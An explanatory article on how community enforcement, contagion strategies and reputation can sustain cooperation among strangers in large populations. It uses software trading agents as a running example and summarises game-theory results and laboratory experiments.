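# Community enforcement and indirect reciprocity in large populations of AI agents

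## Why is cooperation hard among partners who rarely meet again?

Community enforcement and indirect reciprocity are two ways to keep people, firms or software agents honest when the same two partners seldom deal with each other twice. Under community enforcement, third parties as well as the victim punish a defector, which sustains cooperation. Under indirect reciprocity, people help those with a reputation for treating others well. Economists and biologists developed these ideas to explain human societies, and researchers now apply both to AI agents.

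Suppose a buying agent, a program that makes purchases for a company, orders a small dataset from a selling agent for 2 dollars. A properly cleaned dataset is worth 4 dollars to the buyer and costs the seller 1 dollar to prepare. The agents send the payment and the file at the same time, so each has to act before it learns what the other has done. If both are honest, the buyer gains 2 dollars and the seller gains 1 dollar. But the buyer could send a payment that will bounce and get a 4-dollar dataset for nothing. The seller could send a junk file and keep the full 2 dollars. If both cheat, neither receives anything of value. No court will hear a case about 2 dollars, and the two agents will probably never trade again.

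*Observations on Cooperation* (Heller and Mohlin, 2017) begins with two human traders. Alice must deal with Bob, whom she does not know and is unlikely to meet again, so she has little power to retaliate if he cheats. Contracts are incomplete, courts are expensive, and outsiders often cannot verify what happened. Merchants in early long-distance trade faced this problem, and so do strangers who trade online. *Cooperation in Large Societies* (Wolitzky, 2022) gives the example of eBay, where buyer and seller may live thousands of miles apart and often deal with each other only once.

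### The prisoner's dilemma and the donation game

Game theorists model such a trade as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. By convention, the payoff is 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. The gain from defecting on a cooperator is g, and the loss from cooperating with a defector is l, where both are positive. The table gives the row player's payoff.

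| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1 | −l |
| **Defect** | 1 + g | 0 |

Defecting gives a higher payoff in either column, because it adds g if the partner cooperates and avoids the loss l if the partner defects. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Most authors also assume that g is less than 1 + l, so that mutual cooperation gives the largest total payoff.

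Any prisoner's dilemma can be rescaled to fit this table. Suppose T is the payoff from cheating a cooperator, R from mutual cooperation, P from mutual defection and S from being cheated. *Simple Records Support Robust Indirect Reciprocity* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2019) gives the formulas g = (T − R)/(R − P) and l = (P − S)/(R − P). For the buying agent, T = 4, R = 2, P = 0 and S = −2, so g = l = 1. For the selling agent, T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, so again g = l = 1. Although the dollar amounts differ, the two agents face the same temptation to cheat relative to what honest trade is worth to them.

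Much of the work on reciprocity uses a simpler game, the donation game. A donor may pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. When both players act as donor and recipient at once, mutual help pays each of them b − c, and mutual refusal pays 0. A player who takes help and gives none gets b, and a player who helps and gets nothing back is left with −c. Putting these payoffs into the two formulas gives

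g = (b − (b − c))/(b − c) = c/(b − c), and l = (0 − (−c))/(b − c) = c/(b − c).

The donation game is the special case of the prisoner's dilemma in which g = l = c/(b − c). The two are equal because helping costs c whatever the partner does. g is 1/4 when the benefit is five times the cost, and 10 when the benefit is only a tenth larger than the cost. In the dataset trade, the buyer pays 2 dollars for a dataset worth 4 to it, and the seller spends 1 dollar to earn 2. Each side receives twice what it gives up, so g = 1.

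In the donation game, a player gains the same amount by defecting whether the partner cooperates (g) or defects (l). Clark and colleagues call this equality, g = l, a knife-edge case. In many real dilemmas the temptation to defect depends on what the partner is likely to do, which affects how much a stranger needs to know about the partner's past.

### What counts as a stable outcome

A set of strategies is a *Nash equilibrium* if no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. In a prisoner's dilemma played only once, the only Nash equilibrium is for both players to defect.

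Nash equilibrium is a weak test when cooperation rests on threats, because it allows threats that players would never want to carry out. A merchant might announce that one bad deal will make him cheat every later customer. If everyone believes him, nobody cheats him and he never has to carry out the threat, even if doing so would ruin him. A *sequential equilibrium* rules out such threats by requiring each player's plan to be the best available at every point the game could reach, even after someone deviates. Players judge what is best using beliefs about the past that are consistent with rare, independent mistakes.

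In a *strict equilibrium*, any player who deviates does worse. Without strictness, a player might get the same payoff from helping and from refusing, and would then have no self-interested reason to follow the rule that sustains cooperation. Clark and colleagues require strictness partly for this reason and partly because, in ordinary one-shot games, a strict equilibrium can also resist invasion by a small group playing another strategy.

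### Direct reciprocity

The result changes when the same two players meet period after period. Let the discount factor δ be the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next period's payoff relative to this one's. A payoff of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), which is 10 when δ is 0.9 and 100 when δ is 0.99. A low δ can reflect impatience or a good chance that there will be no next period.

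Each player can now cooperate until the partner defects, then defect against that partner forever. Biologists call this kind of cooperation direct reciprocity, because the player who suffered the defection is the one who responds to it. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) shows that it can evolve only if the probability w of another encounter between the same two individuals exceeds c/b.

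In the donation game, two players who keep helping each other expect (b − c)/(1 − w) each, while a player who refuses once collects b and nothing afterwards. Helping is therefore better when (b − c)/(1 − w) > b, or w > c/b. For the two trading agents, c/b is one half, so a better-than-even chance of another deal would be enough to keep both honest.

In the general prisoner's dilemma, the same reasoning gives g ≤ δ/(1 − δ). The left side is the one-time gain from defecting, and the right side is the present value of the payoff of 1 lost in every later period.

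### What a large population does to retaliation

In the standard model of a large society, players have no fixed partner. In each period, N players are randomly paired, and each pair plays one prisoner's dilemma. Wolitzky traces this setup, called random matching, to a 1979 paper by the economist Robert Rosenthal. Each player sees only what happens in his own match. In some versions, players recognise their partners. Under anonymous matching they do not, and they also see no record of a partner's past. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, gives journal refereeing as a real-world example of anonymity, since people there do not know whom they are dealing with.

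Retaliation is easier in the version where all players recognise each other and never forget. If a player cheats, the victim defects every time the two meet again, but the rest of the population has seen nothing and goes on cooperating. The cheat is therefore punished only in later meetings with that victim.

The chance of drawing any particular partner is 1/(N − 1) per period, so a given pair meets on average once every N − 1 periods. Each such meeting now pays the cheat 0 where it would have paid 1. The expected loss is therefore 1/(N − 1) in each later period, and the total, discounted to the present, is δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)). Punishment by the victim alone deters defection only if

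g ≤ δ/((1 − δ)(N − 1)).

When N = 2, this reduces to the two-player condition. In *Communication and Community Enforcement*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2021) use a more general version that allows for committed defectors, who defect in every period regardless of incentives. These players make the condition harder to meet, because future interactions are worth less when a partner might never have cooperated anyway.

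In the dataset trade, g = 1, so the condition becomes (1 − δ)(N − 1) ≤ δ, or 1 − δ ≤ 1/N. This means δ must be at least 0.5 in a population of two, 0.99 in a population of 100, and 0.999999 in a population of one million. An agent with a δ of 0.99 is patient by most standards, but in the population of one million it would gain 1 from cheating and lose only about 0.0001 from the victim's revenge. Lowering the temptation g raises the limit on 1 − δ only roughly in proportion, so if g falls to 0.1, 1 − δ can rise from one millionth to about one hundred-thousandth.

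Whether 1 − δ can be as small as one millionth depends on how long each period lasts. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that if matches come every Δ units of time and the player discounts the future at a rate r, then 1 − δ is roughly rΔ. At 5 per cent a year, an agent in a population of a million satisfies the condition if it trades about once every ten minutes, day and night. Software could trade that often, but any given pair would then meet about once in twenty years, and the threat works only if both agents are still running, under the same names, with the victim's memory intact. If 1 − δ instead represents the chance that an agent drops out after each trade, the agents must survive a million trades on average.

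The product (1 − δ)N separates two regimes. When it is small, each pair meets often relative to the players' patience, and Sugaya and Wolitzky observe that the whole population can then run as a collection of two-player relationships. When it is large, a player can be very patient and trade constantly yet hardly ever meet the same partner within the time he cares about. Retaliation then fails, and cooperation needs some other support.

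A large population does not by itself make cooperation harder, though. If everyone saw every action and the whole population, not only the victim, defected against a cheat from then on, the cheat would lose 1 in every later period. The condition would return to g ≤ δ/(1 − δ), which does not depend on N. The two trading agents would need a δ of one half whether the market held ten agents or ten million. Wolitzky argues that in repeated games generally, the patience cooperation requires need not grow with the group if observation is perfect, but he considers perfect observation an extreme assumption for a large group. Cooperation is hard in a large population because the agents who meet the cheat next do not know what the cheat did.

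### Two substitutes for retaliation

One solution does not require players to identify each other. A victim who cannot find the cheat again can still defect against the next partner. That partner does the same to others, and defection spreads from match to match until it comes back to the player who started it. Economists call this a contagion strategy. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) used it to show that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only their own experience. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) then presented a version that still works with small amounts of noise and does not require extreme patience. Both papers extended older results on long-term relationships between fixed partners to partners who change. Players need almost no information to use a contagion strategy, but it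 punishes many who did nothing wrong.

The other way is to link players' past conduct to their identities. If strangers can learn how a player has treated others, they can refuse to cooperate with a cheat and go on cooperating with everyone else. This idea came out of evolutionary biology. Sigmund (2015), in *The basis of morality*, says Richard Alexander gave it "a star role" in his 1987 book *The Biology of Moral Systems*. A decade later Nowak and Sigmund (1998), in *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, turned it into a formal model in which natural selection can favour helping those who have helped others, even if the same two individuals never meet again. Later models added standing, a kind of reputation that a player keeps after refusing to help someone whose own reputation is bad. Economists had arrived at a similar idea. The other main result in Kandori's paper concerns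 players who carry a label, such as a reputation, a membership or a licence, that changes with their conduct. An eBay rating is one such label. A cheated buyer leaves a bad rating, and the seller loses business from people the buyer will never meet.

Biologists and economists also study somewhat different questions, and their results are easy to confuse. Wolitzky notes that biologists mostly take a few fixed strategies, such as always helping or always refusing, and study which of them spreads. Economists let players choose any strategy and look for equilibria. A biological result of this kind can show that a rule beats the other strategies in the model, but not that it would beat strategies left out. An equilibrium result covers every possible deviation by a single player, but it assumes that the whole population already follows the same rule.

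## Can anonymous strangers deter defection by spreading it?

Suppose a thousand agents trade datasets on the terms described above, under anonymous matching, and one seller sends a junk file in period 1.

Under the contagion strategy that Kandori studied, an agent cooperates as long as all its past matches ended in mutual cooperation. After the first defection in one of its matches, whether its partner's or its own, it defects against everyone. At the start of period 2, the dishonest seller and its victim have both switched to defection. They almost certainly meet two honest partners, who switch as well, so four agents defect in period 3 and about eight in period 4. At first, nearly every partner the seller meets still cooperates, and it earns 1 + g each time. Once it starts to run out of honest partners, it earns close to nothing. The seller suffers because the defection it started has spread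 through the market where it must keep trading, even though nobody has singled it out.

Kandori's model assumes that every partner is a stranger. In Harrington's (1995) *Cooperation in a one-shot Prisoners' Dilemma*, each agent meets some partners regularly and others only once, and knows little about anyone's past conduct. Harrington found that an agent can do best by following a rule of thumb that treats both sorts of partner alike, and that this rule produces cooperation even between agents who never expect to meet again.

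### How fast defection spreads

Let x be the fraction of the population that has switched to defection. An agent will be a defector next period if it or its current partner has already switched, so the new fraction is x + (1 − x)x = 2x − x². The fraction still cooperating is therefore squared each period, from 1 − x to (1 − x)². If one agent in N starts the contagion, the share still cooperating after t periods is (1 − 1/N)^(2^t), which is about exp(−2^t/N). This calculation assumes the random process always follows its average, which is reasonable when N is large.

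Half the population has switched when 2^t = N ln 2. That takes roughly 9 periods when N is 1,000 and 19 when N is 1,000,000.

A step approximation shows how patient the agents must be. Suppose the first defector meets only cooperators for T periods and only defectors afterwards, where T is the time at which half the population has switched. Defecting then pays (1 + g)(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ), and cooperating forever pays 1/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good if

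δ^T ≥ g/(1 + g).

In the dataset trade, g = 1, so δ^T must be at least one half. The table compares the patience this requires with the patience needed when only the victim retaliates.

| Population | Periods until half defect | δ needed with contagion (approximate) | δ needed if only the victim retaliates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 0.93 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.96 | 0.999999 |
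| 1,000,000,000 | 29 | 0.98 | 0.999999999 |

The step is crude, but it has little effect on the threshold here. Summing the defector's payoffs along the whole curve for N = 1,000 also gives about 0.93.

The third column rises slowly because doubling the population adds only one period to T. Wolitzky states more generally that nobody gains by starting a contagion if (1 − δ) log N is close enough to zero. This condition is far easier to meet than the one on (1 − δ)N that applies when only the victim retaliates. But for any fixed δ below 1, defection becomes profitable again in a large enough population, because the collapse comes too late to deter it. With g = 1 and δ = 0.9, this happens at around 140 agents under the step approximation.

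### Why a victim might not pass it on

So far the calculation shows only that nobody wants to start a contagion. The threat also depends on victims being willing to spread the contagion, and a patient victim may not be.

In period 2, the first victim chooses whether to defect. Defecting gains it g, since its new partner almost certainly still cooperates, but it also turns that partner into a defector, which brings forward the collapse that will end the victim's own profitable trades. By period 3, four agents will have switched to defection if the victim defects, and three if it holds back for one period. Since the number doubles each period, starting from three instead of four delays the collapse by log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 of a period. To a very patient agent, that delay is worth about 0.415(1 + g).

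In the dataset trade, g = 1. The victim gains 1 by defecting and loses about 0.83, so it defects. If the helper instead gives up only a fifth of what the recipient gains, g = 0.25, and the victim gains 0.25 by defecting but loses about 0.52. It does better to keep cooperating for at least one more period, and Wolitzky notes that a patient player may want to do so for several. The threat to defect is therefore least credible when the temptation to cheat is weakest, and a cheat who expects the victim to keep cooperating has less to fear.

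Less patient agents care less about a collapse that is several periods away. For g = 0.25 and N = 1,000, the same doubling arithmetic implies that the plain contagion strategy works only if δ is between about 0.84 and 0.91. Below that range, agents would start a contagion, and above it, victims would not spread it.

Kandori's result covers very patient players by assuming that l, the loss from cooperating with a defector, is large enough that victims defect to protect themselves. But after a single defection, the victim knows of only one defector among the N − 1 others and has a 1/(N − 1) chance of meeting that player next. In the example with g = 0.25, where mutual cooperation gives each player a payoff of 1, l would have to be about 270 in a population of 1,000 for the victim to prefer defecting, and about 270,000 in a population of a million. Pei calls the l required in large populations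 "implausibly large".

### Ellison's two repairs

Ellison's *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* removes the condition on l. Ellison makes the contagion milder, so that it is just severe enough to deter the first defection and victims have no reason to avoid spreading it.

His first device is public randomisation, in which everyone sees the same random number between 0 and 1 before each period. A defection in a match sends both partners into a punishment phase, in which they defect against everyone they meet. The punishment continues until the number first exceeds some cut-off q, when the whole population returns to cooperation at once.

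Ellison sets q = δ\*/δ, where δ\* is the level of patience at which an agent would be indifferent between starting a permanent contagion and not starting one. The punishment continues each period with probability q, so agents discount its future by δq, which equals δ\* however patient they are. In the example with g = 0.25 and N = 1,000, δ\* is about 0.84. If the agents' δ is 0.99, q is about 0.85 and a punishment lasts about seven periods on average.

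This leaves agents indifferent about defecting first. It also makes victims willing to join in, because each extra defector does less damage than the one before. The more agents have already switched, the more likely a new defector is to meet agents who were going to defect anyway. So if an agent loses exactly as much as it gains by starting a contagion, it loses less than it gains by joining one already under way. Ellison proves this for any g and l and any even population of at least four. He also shows that with a slightly higher q, agents strictly prefer to follow the rule in both situations.

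Without a public random number, agents can split play into threads by date, which makes patient agents behave as if they were less patient. Suppose they use twelve threads, so that periods 1, 13, 25 and so on form one game, periods 2, 14, 26 and so on form another, and a defection in one thread changes behaviour only in that thread. Successive rounds of a thread are then twelve periods apart, so an agent whose δ is 0.99 discounts between rounds by 0.99¹², or about 0.89. This is within the window from 0.84 to 0.91 where plain contagion works.

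After a defection, a population using the random number always returns to cooperation eventually. If it uses threads instead, the thread where the defection happened never recovers, but the others carry on. Both devices need everyone to coordinate on the same cut-off or calendar, and Wolitzky considers it debatable whether such strategies are realistic.

### Games in which punishing hurts the punisher

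Ellison's repairs rely on players always gaining something immediately when they switch to defection, whatever their partners do. This is true in the prisoner's dilemma but not in many other exchanges.

Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, use the product-choice game to show the difficulty. A seller chooses high or low effort in making a product, and a buyer chooses a high-priced or low-priced version without seeing the seller's choice. Each cell gives the seller's payoff first.

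| | Buyer takes the high-priced version | Buyer takes the low-priced version |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
| **Low effort** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

The seller always gains by cutting effort. The buyer has no such temptation, because she prefers the expensive version from a diligent seller and the cheap version from a lazy one. If the game is played once, the only equilibrium is for the seller to exert low effort and the buyer to choose the cheap version.

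Suppose M sellers and M buyers meet at random, and everyone plans to answer any deviation by switching permanently to that bad equilibrium. In period 1, one seller cuts his effort. As far as his buyer can tell, the other M − 1 sellers are still honest. Her expected payoff in period 2 is (2M − 3)/M if she sticks with the high-priced version and (M − 1)/M if she punishes by taking the low-priced one. With 100 sellers, these are 1.97 and 0.99. Punishing would also turn an honest seller into a lazy one, which would damage her own future trade. She therefore has no reason to punish now or later, and Deb and González-Díaz prove that the plan fails for every δ when M is greater than 2.

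In their draft of the paper, Deb and González-Díaz (2014) point out that a small change to the prisoner's dilemma is enough to cause this. If the buyer earned more than 2 by taking the low-priced version from a diligent seller, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma and contagion could work. It fails here because the buyer doesn't gain by defecting against a diligent seller.

### Building trust before punishing

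A buyer would be willing to punish if she believed that most sellers had already started defecting. Deb and González-Díaz construct a three-phase equilibrium that gives her this belief by delaying the punishment.

1. For a long first phase, sellers put in high effort and buyers take the high-priced version. A buyer who meets a lazy seller carries on as if nothing had happened until the phase ends, and then switches permanently to the low-priced version.
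2. In a second, relatively short phase, sellers put in low effort while buyers still take the high-priced version. Anyone who sees a departure from this plan switches to the bad equilibrium for good.
3. From then on, everyone returns to high effort and the high-priced version, again with permanent punishment for any deviation.

The argument depends on what a cheated buyer believes. In this equilibrium, anyone who sees a deviation concludes that some seller first deviated in period 1. That seller knows buyers will turn against him after the first phase anyway, so he keeps cutting effort until then. If the phase is long enough, he will probably have met every buyer by its end. The cheated buyer therefore expects all the other buyers to switch to the low-priced version when she does. Her own switch hardly changes what happens next, and the low-priced version is the better choice in a market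 about to collapse.

The second phase deals with the unlikely case of a buyer who meets low effort in every period of the first phase. She would realise that she had met the same seller each time and that no other buyer knew about his low effort. The seller does not know this, so he will keep cutting effort, and contagion will spread from the start of the third phase whatever she does. If the second phase is long enough, she prefers to take the cheaper version at once, because sellers put in low effort during that phase anyway.

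This works without names, records, messages or a public random number, and patient players earn almost the full payoff of honest trade. The game must have a strict Nash equilibrium to serve as the punishment, and a pair of actions from which one player wants to deviate while the other strictly prefers to stay. The players must also be patient and the communities not too small. In the draft, Deb and González-Díaz suggest that about twenty people should be enough for most games.

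The weak point is the belief that makes a buyer willing to punish. If she has dealt with honest sellers for years and then gets one bad product, she has to conclude that the cheating began on the first day and that she has avoided it until now by luck. Sequential equilibrium allows this belief because it does not restrict which of several improbable mistakes a player blames. A real buyer would more likely think that one seller had just cheated her, and then she would have no reason to punish.

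Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, prove a much more general result, a folk theorem for anonymous matching in essentially every game. A folk theorem shows that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. The only restriction on the game is full dimensionality, which means roughly that each player's payoff can vary independently of the others'. The result allows some pairs to meet more often than others and requires no records, communication or public randomisation.

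Unlike contagion, their construction can give individual players their own incentives even though nobody can identify anyone. In Wolitzky's example from the prisoner's dilemma, one player is assigned to defect for a long block of periods while everyone else cooperates. If a second player defects too, the number of defectors doubles, and the others can detect this statistically from how often they meet defection. He describes the full construction as rather complicated.

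The theorem shows what is possible for a fixed population as δ approaches 1, not that strangers would find such a strategy. Wolitzky says that such results may seem "too good to be true". These results also assume that everyone is rational and known to be so. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that in large populations, even a small chance that each player is a committed defector makes cooperation impossible under anonymity.

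### What people do in the laboratory

Duffy and Ochs (2008), in *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, tested Kandori's idea on students at the University of Pittsburgh. Mutual cooperation paid each player 20 cents and mutual defection paid each 10. If only one player defected, the defector got 30 cents and the cooperator got nothing. These payoffs give g = l = 1, as in the dataset trade. After each round the game continued with probability 0.9, so δ was effectively 0.9. They checked that with these numbers plain contagion is a sequential equilibrium for every even group size up to 30, the number of computers in their laboratory.

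In groups of 14 with a new random partner each round, people cooperated 7.5 per cent of the time, compared with 54.9 per cent when they kept one partner throughout each game. The two treatments began at similar levels, with 43 and 48 per cent cooperating in the first round. Between the first and second halves of the sessions, cooperation fell from 10.5 to 4.5 per cent under random matching and rose from 46 to 63 per cent with fixed partners.

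Groups of six did not cooperate at significantly different rates from groups of 14 under either random matching or fixed pairing, although smaller groups should have helped because defection returns to its source sooner. In the groups of six, cooperation was 14.9 per cent with random matching and 50.5 per cent with fixed partners. When Duffy and Ochs moved groups that had learned to cooperate in fixed pairs to random matching, cooperation dropped at once and then declined towards zero.

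Selfishness explains only part of this. In further sessions, Duffy and Ochs first asked 42 people how many of the other 13 in their group would have to cooperate in a single round before they would too. A third said they would never cooperate, and the rest gave an average of 8. Only about a quarter of the 42 then cooperated in that round, far fewer than most of the willing had required, and cooperation averaged 4.3 per cent in the repeated games that followed. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, and a group that starts near it will stay there unless many people switch to cooperating together. The groups could have used the random number displayed after every round to restart cooperation, as Ellison proposed. A few people tried cooperating again whenever a new game began, but they became discouraged.

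Ellison suggested that, given Kandori's theorem, medieval merchants might not have needed the institutions that spread word of each trader's reputation. Duffy and Ochs conclude that their experiment supports the older view that merchants did need them.

A second experiment gave a more hopeful result. Camera and Casari (2009), in *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, put 160 students at Purdue University into groups of four, with a 0.95 chance of another round and a weaker temptation to defect (g = l = 1/3). Students who saw only their own matches cooperated 59.5 per cent of the time, and the rate rose from 55 per cent in the first two games to 67 per cent in the last two. The table compares the anonymous treatments of the two experiments.

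| Where | Group size | Chance of another round | g | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 14 | 0.90 | 1 | 7.5% |
| Pittsburgh | 6 | 0.90 | 1 | 14.9% |
| Purdue | 14 | 0.95 | 1/3 | 23.6% |
| Purdue | 4 | 0.95 | 1/3 | 59.5% |

Theory allows full cooperation in every row. For the groups of four, Camera and Casari calculate that a δ of 0.443 would be enough, less than half the value they used. The Purdue groups of 14 played only one game, so they had less chance to learn, but first-time players in groups of four did much better than 23.6 per cent. Group size seems to affect people's cooperation more than the slow, logarithmic growth in the patience required would suggest. Neither experiment tested groups larger than 14, so the thresholds for thousands or millions of agents come only from theory.

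Some of the Purdue students behaved as the contagion strategy prescribes. After meeting a defector, the average person cooperated less, and the effect lasted. But about 40 per cent of choices did not fit the strategy. *Group Size and Cooperation among Strangers* (Duffy and Xie, 2016) cites a later experiment by Camera and colleagues that also found that people in this situation follow widely different strategies.

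Camera and Casari's other treatments suggest that people dislike punishing those who have done nothing wrong. In one, everyone saw all the choices in the group, but without names. All four members could then have started defecting as soon as anyone cheated, which lowers the δ required from 0.443 to 0.25. Cooperation stayed at 58.6 per cent. When people could also see who had made each choice, it rose to 81.5 per cent, and they mostly defected against those who had cheated them personally.

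In another treatment, people saw only their own matches but could pay 5 points to take 10 away from the partner they had just faced. A self-interested player should never pay, because the two may not meet again and would not recognise each other if they did. People paid anyway, mostly to punish defectors, and cooperation reached 74.2 per cent. Cooperators who had just met a defector cooperated in the next round 75.5 per cent of the time if they had paid to punish, and 46.7 per cent if they had not. The people who chose to pay may already have been more cooperative, but the pattern fits Camera and Casari's reading that being able to punish the defector directly kept many victims from defecting against their next partner.

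Duffy and Xie varied how many people witness each defection by having a population of 12 play a prisoner's dilemma either in pairs or in groups of six, with new random groups each round. In a group of six, one defection leads five others to start defecting at once, so contagion spreads faster and victims have less to gain by slowing it. With δ at 0.9, they calculate that contagion in pairs can deter defection if the gain from defecting is at most about 0.70 of the payoff from full cooperation. The limit rises to 0.85 in groups of six and 0.90 when all twelve play together. In the laboratory, people cooperated significantly more in groups of six than in pairs.

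## What do errors and permanent defectors do to collective punishment?

Agents using the contagion strategy respond to an accident as they would to fraud. Suppose a thousand agents trade datasets, and each sends a corrupted file by mistake once in a million trades. The first mistake comes after about a thousand periods. Under plain contagion, that mistake soon ends cooperation permanently. Kandori called the strategy fragile and thought this might be why people seldom rely on such a norm.

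### Rare errors in small and large populations

Ellison's version handles errors better because its punishments end. In the earlier example with g = 0.25 and δ = 0.99, they last about seven periods on average, so one error every thousand periods disturbs less than 1 per cent of periods. The average length falls to about six as δ approaches 1, so greater patience does not make an error more harmful. Wolitzky gives this as the reason Ellison's strategies are robust to small amounts of noise. If N stays fixed and the error rate ε shrinks towards zero, punishments become rare while the harm from each stays bounded, so the population cooperates in almost every period.

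The result depends on Nε, the expected number of errors per period. A million agents with the same one-in-a-million error rate make one error per period on average. Punishments also have to last longer, about twelve periods by the step approximation, because defection takes longer to spread back to the agent that started it. New errors therefore occur during every punishment and soon after each time cooperation resumes.

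This wastes trade and also weakens the deterrent. An agent that defects on purpose in the small market causes a collapse that would not otherwise have happened. In the large market, other agents' mistakes would have caused the collapse anyway, so the agent only brings it forward by a period or so and loses little by cheating. Wolitzky notes that Ellison's result no longer holds if Nε stays constant as the population grows, let alone if ε itself stays constant.

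### Punishing only some failures

In *Noise-Tolerant Community Enforcement and the Strength of Small Stakes*, Fudenberg and Wolitzky (2024) looked for the best outcome a community can achieve when errors never stop. They model an infinite population in which a trade succeeds with probability p if both partners cooperate, and always fails otherwise. Each player survives to the next period with probability γ, and newcomers replace those who leave. Matching is not anonymous, since partners see each other's past successes and failures, but they don't see who caused a failure.

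In the "tolerant contagion" strategy, everyone starts as a cooperator. Two cooperators cooperate with each other, but if either partner is a defector, both defect and the trade fails. Each time a trade fails, there is a probability φ that every cooperator in the pair permanently becomes a defector. A cooperator who meets a defector may therefore become one too.

A lower φ spares more innocent players, but φ must be high enough to deter cheating. Let μ be the share of cooperators in the population. Two partners are both cooperators with probability μ², which is also a cooperator's expected payoff per period over the rest of its life. Cheating gains g, makes failure more likely by p, and so costs the cheat its future trade with extra probability pφ. Deterrence requires

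g ≤ pφμ²γ/(1 − γ).

For μ to stay constant, the newcomers who replace departing defectors must balance the cooperators who turn into defectors:

(1 − γ)(1 − μ) = γφμ(1 − pμ).

Choosing the smallest φ that deters cheating and substituting it into the second equation gives μ² − (1 + g)μ + g/p = 0. The larger solution is

μ = (1 + g)/2 + √(((1 + g)/2)² − g/p),

and the average payoff is μ². If p is below 4g/(1 + g)², the equation has no solution and cooperation is impossible. The survival probability γ cancels out as long as it is high enough, because players who live longer need a milder punishment but also suffer more accidents. With γ = 0.99, g = 0.25 and p = 0.95, only about one failure in 360 has to count.

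Fudenberg and Wolitzky compare this with two players who trade only with each other and use a similarly tolerant rule. The two players' best average payoff is 1 − g(1 − p)/p. The table applies both formulas to a market in which 5 per cent of honest trades fail.

| Gain from defecting, g | Average payoff among strangers | Average payoff with a fixed partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.988 | 0.995 |
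| 0.25 | 0.964 | 0.987 |
| 0.50 | 0.884 | 0.974 |
| 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.968 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0.947 |

Among strangers, cooperation disappears once g passes about 0.63. In the dataset trade, where g = 1, cooperation among strangers would require p = 1, so any noise rules it out. Fixed partners suffer only from their own failed trades, but in a community each failure can also lead players whose trades had always gone well to start defecting.

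Fudenberg and Wolitzky conclude that communities have a comparative advantage in small-stakes dealings. If trading widely is more productive, perhaps because it allows specialisation, a society should trade widely where errors are rare and cheating gains little, and keep riskier business for long-term partners. This conclusion assumes that the temptation to cheat grows faster than the value of honest trade as the stakes rise. The assumption is standard, but they say they know of no direct evidence for it.

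The comparison also excludes equilibria in which two matched players defect on each other even though cooperating would be an equilibrium of their match that both prefer. Without that restriction, strangers can sometimes do as well as fixed partners. A more practical improvement is to let players decline a trade and record it as "avoided" instead of "failed". Meeting a defector then doesn't harm a cooperator, and contagion stops. The average payoff rises to the square of the fixed-partner figure, or about 0.90 instead of 0 for the dataset trade with p = 0.95.

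### Players who always defect

The errors discussed so far are random, so an agent that errs today will probably behave normally tomorrow, whereas a committed defector cheats every time. Ellison recognised that one such player is enough to stop contagious punishment from sustaining cooperation, because the defector sets off another collapse each time the population starts cooperating again.

In *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that no other strategy solves the problem under anonymous matching. If each player is independently a committed defector with some fixed probability, however small, the average payoff in every Nash equilibrium approaches the mutual-defection payoff as the population grows. This holds however patient the players are, even if δ is so close to 1 that (1 − δ)N is tiny.

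In the proof, an ordinary agent imitates a committed defector by defecting in every period. If there are n committed defectors, the market then behaves exactly as it would with n + 1. The other agents can respond to the imitation only if they can tell n + 1 from n, and they do not know n. In a market of 10,000 where each agent has a 1 per cent chance of being committed, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is about 10. Counts of 90 or 110 would be unsurprising, so one extra defector is almost impossible to detect.

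Sugaya and Wolitzky measure this by comparing the distribution of the number of apparent defectors when the agent follows the rule with the distribution when it imitates a committed defector. They use the total variation distance between the two, which is the most that the imitation can change the probability of any event that depends on this number. If the expected number of committed defectors, m, is large but a small part of the population, the distance is about 1/√(2πm), which is 0.04 for m = 100 and 0.004 for m = 10,000.

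An imitator's expected payoff is therefore close to a committed defector's. In equilibrium, an ordinary agent must do at least as well as an imitator, so it cannot earn much less than a committed defector. But whenever an ordinary agent cooperates, a defector facing the same anonymous population earns more, so the gap can stay small only if ordinary agents almost never cooperate.

An earlier draft, *Do a Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel?* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020), gives the distance multiplied by (1 + g)/min(g, l) as an upper bound on ordinary players' average payoff. The table applies this bound to markets where 1 per cent of agents are committed defectors on average. Full cooperation would give an average payoff of 1.

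| Population | Expected committed defectors | Distance | Ceiling if g = l = 1 | Ceiling if g = l = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 1 (no limit) |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.008 | 0.02 |

In the largest market, about 99 per cent of agents would cooperate if the incentives were right, but when g = l = 1 they can get less than 1 per cent of the value of honest trade.

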